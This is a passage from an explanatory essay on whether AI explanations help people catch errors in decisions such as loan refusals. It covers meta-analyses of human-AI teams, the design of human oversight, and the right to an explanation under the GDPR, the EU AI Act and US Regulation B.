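A maze is an unusually favourable case because the explanation can prove the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however the system found it. A SHAP value of −0.5 for income may show an officer how the lender's system reached a refusal, but it can't show whether the applicant would repay. The closest equivalent at a bank would be an explanation that points to a fact the officer can check, such as a debt the applicant has already paid off. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure every wrong answer came with a visible fault, which LIME and SHAP don't guarantee.

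### Hundreds of experiments combined

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and can show whether these findings are typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

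Vaccaro and colleagues compared people who had AI help with people working alone, and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. People with AI help did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean scoring 2.3 points lower. For decisions between fixed options, the shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

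Wilson and colleagues cite this review to show that combining people with an AI works only when the people are better at the task than the AI. In those cases the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46, and in the others it fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one research team's experiments, in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on two tasks. People alone classified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly, and 90 percent with the AI's help. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

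Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Explanations may still help in some cases, because the analysis compared experiments that also differed in other ways, and an average can hide benefits in some tasks and harm in others. But the result is evidence against expecting that adding explanations to every system will improve decisions.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of this work. A model from another company also checked samples and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

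| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Results compared with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Effect compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Link with explanations | None significant | Larger gains over people alone |

Even with more capable AI, people still did better with its help than without it, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The two shortfalls come from different tasks and participants, so we can't conclude from them that teamwork has become worse.

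The positive result for explanations is new, but it doesn't show that people got better at spotting errors. AI help raised people's scores most when the AI was better than they were. An explanation that only persuaded people to accept more of a better AI's answers would produce the same result, as in the early studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised. The 2026 analysis reports no such link for the comparison with the better of the human or the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have had other features that helped.

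Evidence about expertise is mixed. The 2024 analysis included doctors, students and online workers, and the type of participant made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on tutoring decisions, cites evidence that non-experts are more prone to over-reliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is right. A loan officer has more experience and more at stake than an online worker, but also has many files to get through each day. The simpler experiments could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the officer would perform.

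### Single counterfactuals and ranges

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite a finding that only 7 percent of papers proposing methods for counterfactual explanation include any user evaluation. They compared ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single altered case, with interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. For the refused loan applicant, a single counterfactual could be an income of 35 with a debt of 10. An interval version could be any income of at least 35 with any debt of at most 10. Every combination within these ranges satisfies the lender's rule, so the applicant learns about many successful cases.

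In an online study, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group received no explanation, a second received feature importance scores, a third received single counterfactuals, and a fourth received interval counterfactuals. The study had three parts, which separated the quality of people's estimates from their understanding of the model and their willingness to rely on it.

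| Task | Interval counterfactuals | Single counterfactuals | Feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the price after seeing the AI's prediction | Smaller errors | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Guess the AI's prediction | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choose between the AI's estimate and one's own | Chose the AI more often | No significant difference | No significant difference |

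Every comparison in the table is with the group that received no explanation. Röber and colleagues treat the smaller errors in the first part as evidence of better understanding. But participants could see the AI's price, so they may have stayed closer to it. Guessing the AI's prediction for a new house is a more direct test of understanding, and none of the explanations helped participants do that.

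Choosing the AI more often was sensible in this study, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. The increase alone doesn't show whether they chose the AI in the right cases. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, because every group then chose the AI most of the time. The study supports interval counterfactuals over no explanation, at least for house prices. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, so the study doesn't establish that intervals are better than single counterfactuals, although Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior.

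The explanations people prefer also depend on what they are trying to do. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people about explanations of automated devices' behavior, such as a lamp unexpectedly coming on. Participants preferred a statement of the cause when they were short of time, because the wording was simpler, and a counterfactual when they wanted to fix the problem. The study did not measure whether the explanations improved their decisions.

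### Why explanations help in some tasks and not others

Lack of effort explains part of the pattern. Higher pay and easier checks reduced over-reliance in the maze task, and cognitive forcing reduced it in the meal task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee, so their participants had no financial reason to study the coefficients. But motivation isn't enough if an explanation doesn't help people check the answer. Bansal and colleagues paid for every correct answer, with a bonus on the review task for beating the system, and their explanations still didn't help.

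Highlighting words in a beer review shows which ones influenced the system, but readers still have to read the whole review to check the system's answer. A mostly negative review can contain several cheerful phrases, and highlighting them makes the wrong answer look better supported. By contrast, checking a highlighted path through a large maze takes far less work than solving the maze.

*AI Knows Best?* cites other evidence that the content of an explanation matters. Causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. Misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and a wrong picture and wrong text together could mislead people even more. When the picture and text conflicted, people were more likely to question the answer, so a bank could use such conflicts as a warning.

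Another possibility is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Buçinca and colleagues favour this account, and it fits the finding that explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers in two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks. But it can't explain every result. People didn't follow the apartment model more closely on ordinary apartments when they could see its coefficients, and neither feature scores nor single counterfactuals significantly increased reliance on the house price model. In the largest mazes, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

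Whether people can check the answer accounts for more of these results. When an explanation makes a mistake easy to see, people can use it to reject bad advice. Otherwise, they have to rely mostly on their own knowledge of the case and their general impression of the system. An officer who knows that an applicant's job is about to end could improve on a recommendation without any explanation, but an officer who knows only what is in the file could be misled by a plausible-looking explanation.

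### Can human oversight be made to work?

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green objects that most evidence shows people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Green adds that these policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's argument that the policies leave a "loophole" through which agencies can adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results.

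The experiments support Green's first objection to the most common arrangement, in which a person receives a finished recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and has to approve it. But people improved on the AI when they were better than it at recognising birds, and several design changes helped them catch mistakes, so the experiments don't show that oversight must fail.

One of the simplest measures was a warning about unusual cases. A bank could use software to flag applications that differ greatly from its past records, much as Burger's detector flagged LIME's odd copies, and have officers look at those first. This would miss errors in ordinary-looking files, and officers would pay less attention to the warning if it appeared on every other case. The bank could also ask officers for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation, but this would use up some of the time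 the system was supposed to save.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person repeat all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. The 2024 analysis found only three such experiments, and their average effect of 0.22 was not statistically significant. At a bank, officers could spend their time confirming incomes, debts and guarantors instead of second-guessing the system's estimate of default risk.

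Overseers also need a job they can do properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The participants wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers.

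Faas and colleagues draw on an account of effective oversight by Sterz and colleagues. In that account, overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, which fatigue can undermine, and the motivation to do the job well. An explanation can supply some of the knowledge but does little to help an officer who is exhausted or has no authority to reverse a refusal. Faas and colleagues turned their workshop findings into twelve design considerations, but they didn't measure whether following them leads overseers to catch more errors.

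Green's objection about accountability applies even if a better interface exists. An agency could point to successful experiments elsewhere without finding out whether its own staff catch mistakes. To find out, it could mix past cases with known outcomes into their work, including some the system got wrong, and count how many errors they correct and how many right answers they overrule. The test would need a fair number of cases, because an officer who corrected 15 of 20 errors might have a long-run correction rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent.

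## The legal right to an explanation

In the European Union, a refused loan applicant who wants to make the lender explain its decision must rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still express their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

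Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation that makes such decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the organisation collects data, whether from the person or from someone else. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request the information, including after a refusal. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision, listing a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals introduce an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they aren't binding.

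### The dispute over whether the right exists

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that legislators had put the right to an explanation in the recital and left it out of Article 22. They also argued that a company gives notice under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so it can only describe how the system works in general, and that Article 15 uses the same words. On this reading, the invented lender could tell every applicant that it considers income, debt and guarantors, and would not have to tell the refused applicant anything more.

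Selbst and Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. Their test was whether it helps that person use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. A description that is the same for every applicant often fails this test.

Even scholars who accepted the right doubted that it would help many people. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many automated decisions fall outside these rules because Article 22 covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. A bank that had an officer review each refusal could argue that the article no longer applied.

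### Who makes the decision, the bank or the credit bureau?

The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, narrowed this gap in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. If the Court had agreed, the applicant could have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

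Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe the ruling in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A credit bureau therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee sends the refusal letter.

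### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed what a credit assessment company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed a very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

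An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule over a period of a year.

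The Court of Justice did not adopt this list and reasoned instead from the purpose of the information (paragraphs 55 to 58 of the judgment). People have a right to give their view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The ruling largely settles the dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles, at least for decisions under Article 22.

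Under paragraph 59, a company can't comply just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The invented lender's rule is short enough that stating it in words would probably be enough. A bank that uses a large neural network has to find another way, because the Court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

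In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation. But the Court left the finding to the Vienna court, and in paragraph 61 it required that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. An applicant who is told only "With a debt of 5, you would have received the loan" does not learn that the lender also considered income and guarantors. A lender that wants to rely on paragraph 62 would be safer listing all the data it used and giving several counterfactuals.

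Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that objects on this ground, or because the explanation would reveal other people's data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access that would compromise a business secret.

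The judgment gives people less than Vredenburgh wanted. CK can learn whether her address lowered her score, but the right of access does not oblige the company to show that using addresses is reasonable. She would have to raise that issue when she contests the decision, or rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains its own right to an explanation. Under Article 86, the organisation using the system, called the deployer, must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions and public benefits. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental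 rights.

Article 86 matters most when a human makes the final decision. It requires only that the decision be based on the system's output, although recital 171 narrows this to decisions based mainly on that output. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that the SCHUFA ruling had already removed much of the need for a separate right. They argue that legislators must still have meant to add something, so the article should cover any use that could substantially influence the result. In their view, a bank also cannot avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor preparatory task.

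Article 14 is about the decision-maker instead of the affected person. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid but does not require an explanation of every output. That seems sensible, since in experiments explanations often failed to help people catch errors. But a provider could meet the duty to make overruling possible without anyone checking whether overseers overrule the right outputs.

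### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These sections include the duty to design for human oversight (Article 14, in Section 2), which therefore does not yet apply.

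The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and its exceptions do not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk marks passages that the omnibus changed, and its *Article 86* page has no such mark. The right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026.

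In practice, the right may cover hardly any systems so far. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has been postponed, so a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that list already exists.

The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems that enter the market or go into use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reads the clause the same way. Because the Act counts deployers as operators, the clause, taken literally, exempts every credit scoring system that a private bank uses today. The exemption continues after December 2027 unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public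 authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that suppliers may keep selling an unchanged system without additional requirements or certification. This justifies sparing them the cost of redesigning a product, but a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. Until a court decides, an applicant who relies on Article 86 alone is taking a risk.

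Banks that buy their systems also face a practical problem. The bank has the duty to explain, but the vendor's duty under Article 13 to supply the information needed to interpret the output has been postponed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation come with a card describing its meaning and limits, which could help vendors meet Article 13 and banks meet Article 86.

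For loans, the EU's new consumer credit directive may be more useful than either the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act. National laws implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, even in part, consumers can ask for a clear explanation, express their view and request a review. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what this explanation should contain because the wording is similar, but notes that not everyone agrees. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for consumer loans.

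### Article 22 under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that it allows automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

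National governments seem less keen on the change. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes how that position treats personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The Council may have left the article alone, though the omission doesn't prove this. Final negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done when White reported on 22 October. The existing Article 22 and the Court's rulings on it apply until an agreed text takes effect.

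### Credit notices in the US and new rules in the UK

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit has to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, and a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

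The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. For scoring systems, it allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or below the average of all applicants. These two methods can produce different reasons. Suppose a lender scores people by income minus debt, and refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10. If those who barely pass have an average income of 32 and an average debt of 5, the applicant is 2 points behind them on income and 5 points behind on debt, so debt comes first. If the average for all applicants is an income of 40 and a debt of 12, the applicant is 10 points behind on income and 2 points ahead on debt, so the notice would name income.

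For a simple sum like this one, the gaps are SHAP values with their signs reversed, and the comparison group is the reference. US law therefore lets lenders choose the reference, and SHAP explanations vary with that choice. The notice also doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The word "income" alone may be enough, so the applicant may not learn what income would have been sufficient.

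The United Kingdom has loosened its rules on automated decisions. It kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with provisions that took effect in early 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The European Commission has proposed a similar change for the EU. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow it.

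Some countries give people a much weaker right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and of how an organisation processes it, but not to any information about a decision.

### Which explanation meets which duty

None of these laws prescribes a technical method. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the right to an explanation extends to any evidence that helps people understand how an organisation reached its decision. The table shows how well each type of explanation would probably meet three of the duties. These assessments are based on an interpretation of the legal texts, and courts may disagree with some of them.

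| Duty | Attribution | Rule | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Partial: shows which data mattered, but not how they led to the result | Good, if it matches the system | Possibly enough, with a list of the data used |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Partial: can identify the main elements | Good for the main elements | Partial: may leave out a main element |
| US Regulation B | Good: ranks the reasons | Good, if it includes every principal reason | Weak alone: may leave out a principal reason |

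The refused applicant's SHAP values were equal for income and debt, so they would support a US notice that names both. They are not enough under the GDPR, because they don't show that the lender subtracts debt from income or that a guarantor would have helped. The rule "we refuse applicants without a guarantor if income minus debt is below 25" describes the procedure itself. The anchor for this refusal is a weaker answer because its thresholds differ from the lender's.

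When a bank officer makes the final decision, Article 86 also requires the bank to explain the system's role, for example whether the officer looked at anything besides the score and had the power to depart from it. That information comes from the bank's procedures and the officer's notes, so no method that only queries the classifier can fully satisfy the article.

### Must the explanation be faithful?

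US law has the clearest requirement. Under the commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and must include every principal reason. A lender whose system relied heavily on postcodes could not send a notice that mentions only income, even if a higher income would have reversed the refusal.

Under the GDPR, the words "actually applied" lead to a similar result. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a favourable assessment that did not match the refusal. The Court of Justice held that if the company had used a different profile, it had to explain how it arrived at that one. A bank that explains a neural network with a surrogate therefore takes a legal risk wherever the two differ. High average fidelity would be little defence, since the right concerns each person's own decision. Article 86 requires "clear and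 meaningful" explanations and does not mention accuracy. But recital 171 calls for explanations that give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a false one could hardly do that.

These laws do not set a minimum fidelity score or require a bank to test its explanations before sending them. They also give the applicant few ways to check them, although a bank in a dispute has reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge. The Vienna court asked whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify the company's account. The Court of Justice answered that she could demand an explanation of the procedure actually used, and it left decisions about any protected material to an authority or a court. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the information it needs from the company, so it could check a counterfactual by asking for the system's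 decision on the altered file.
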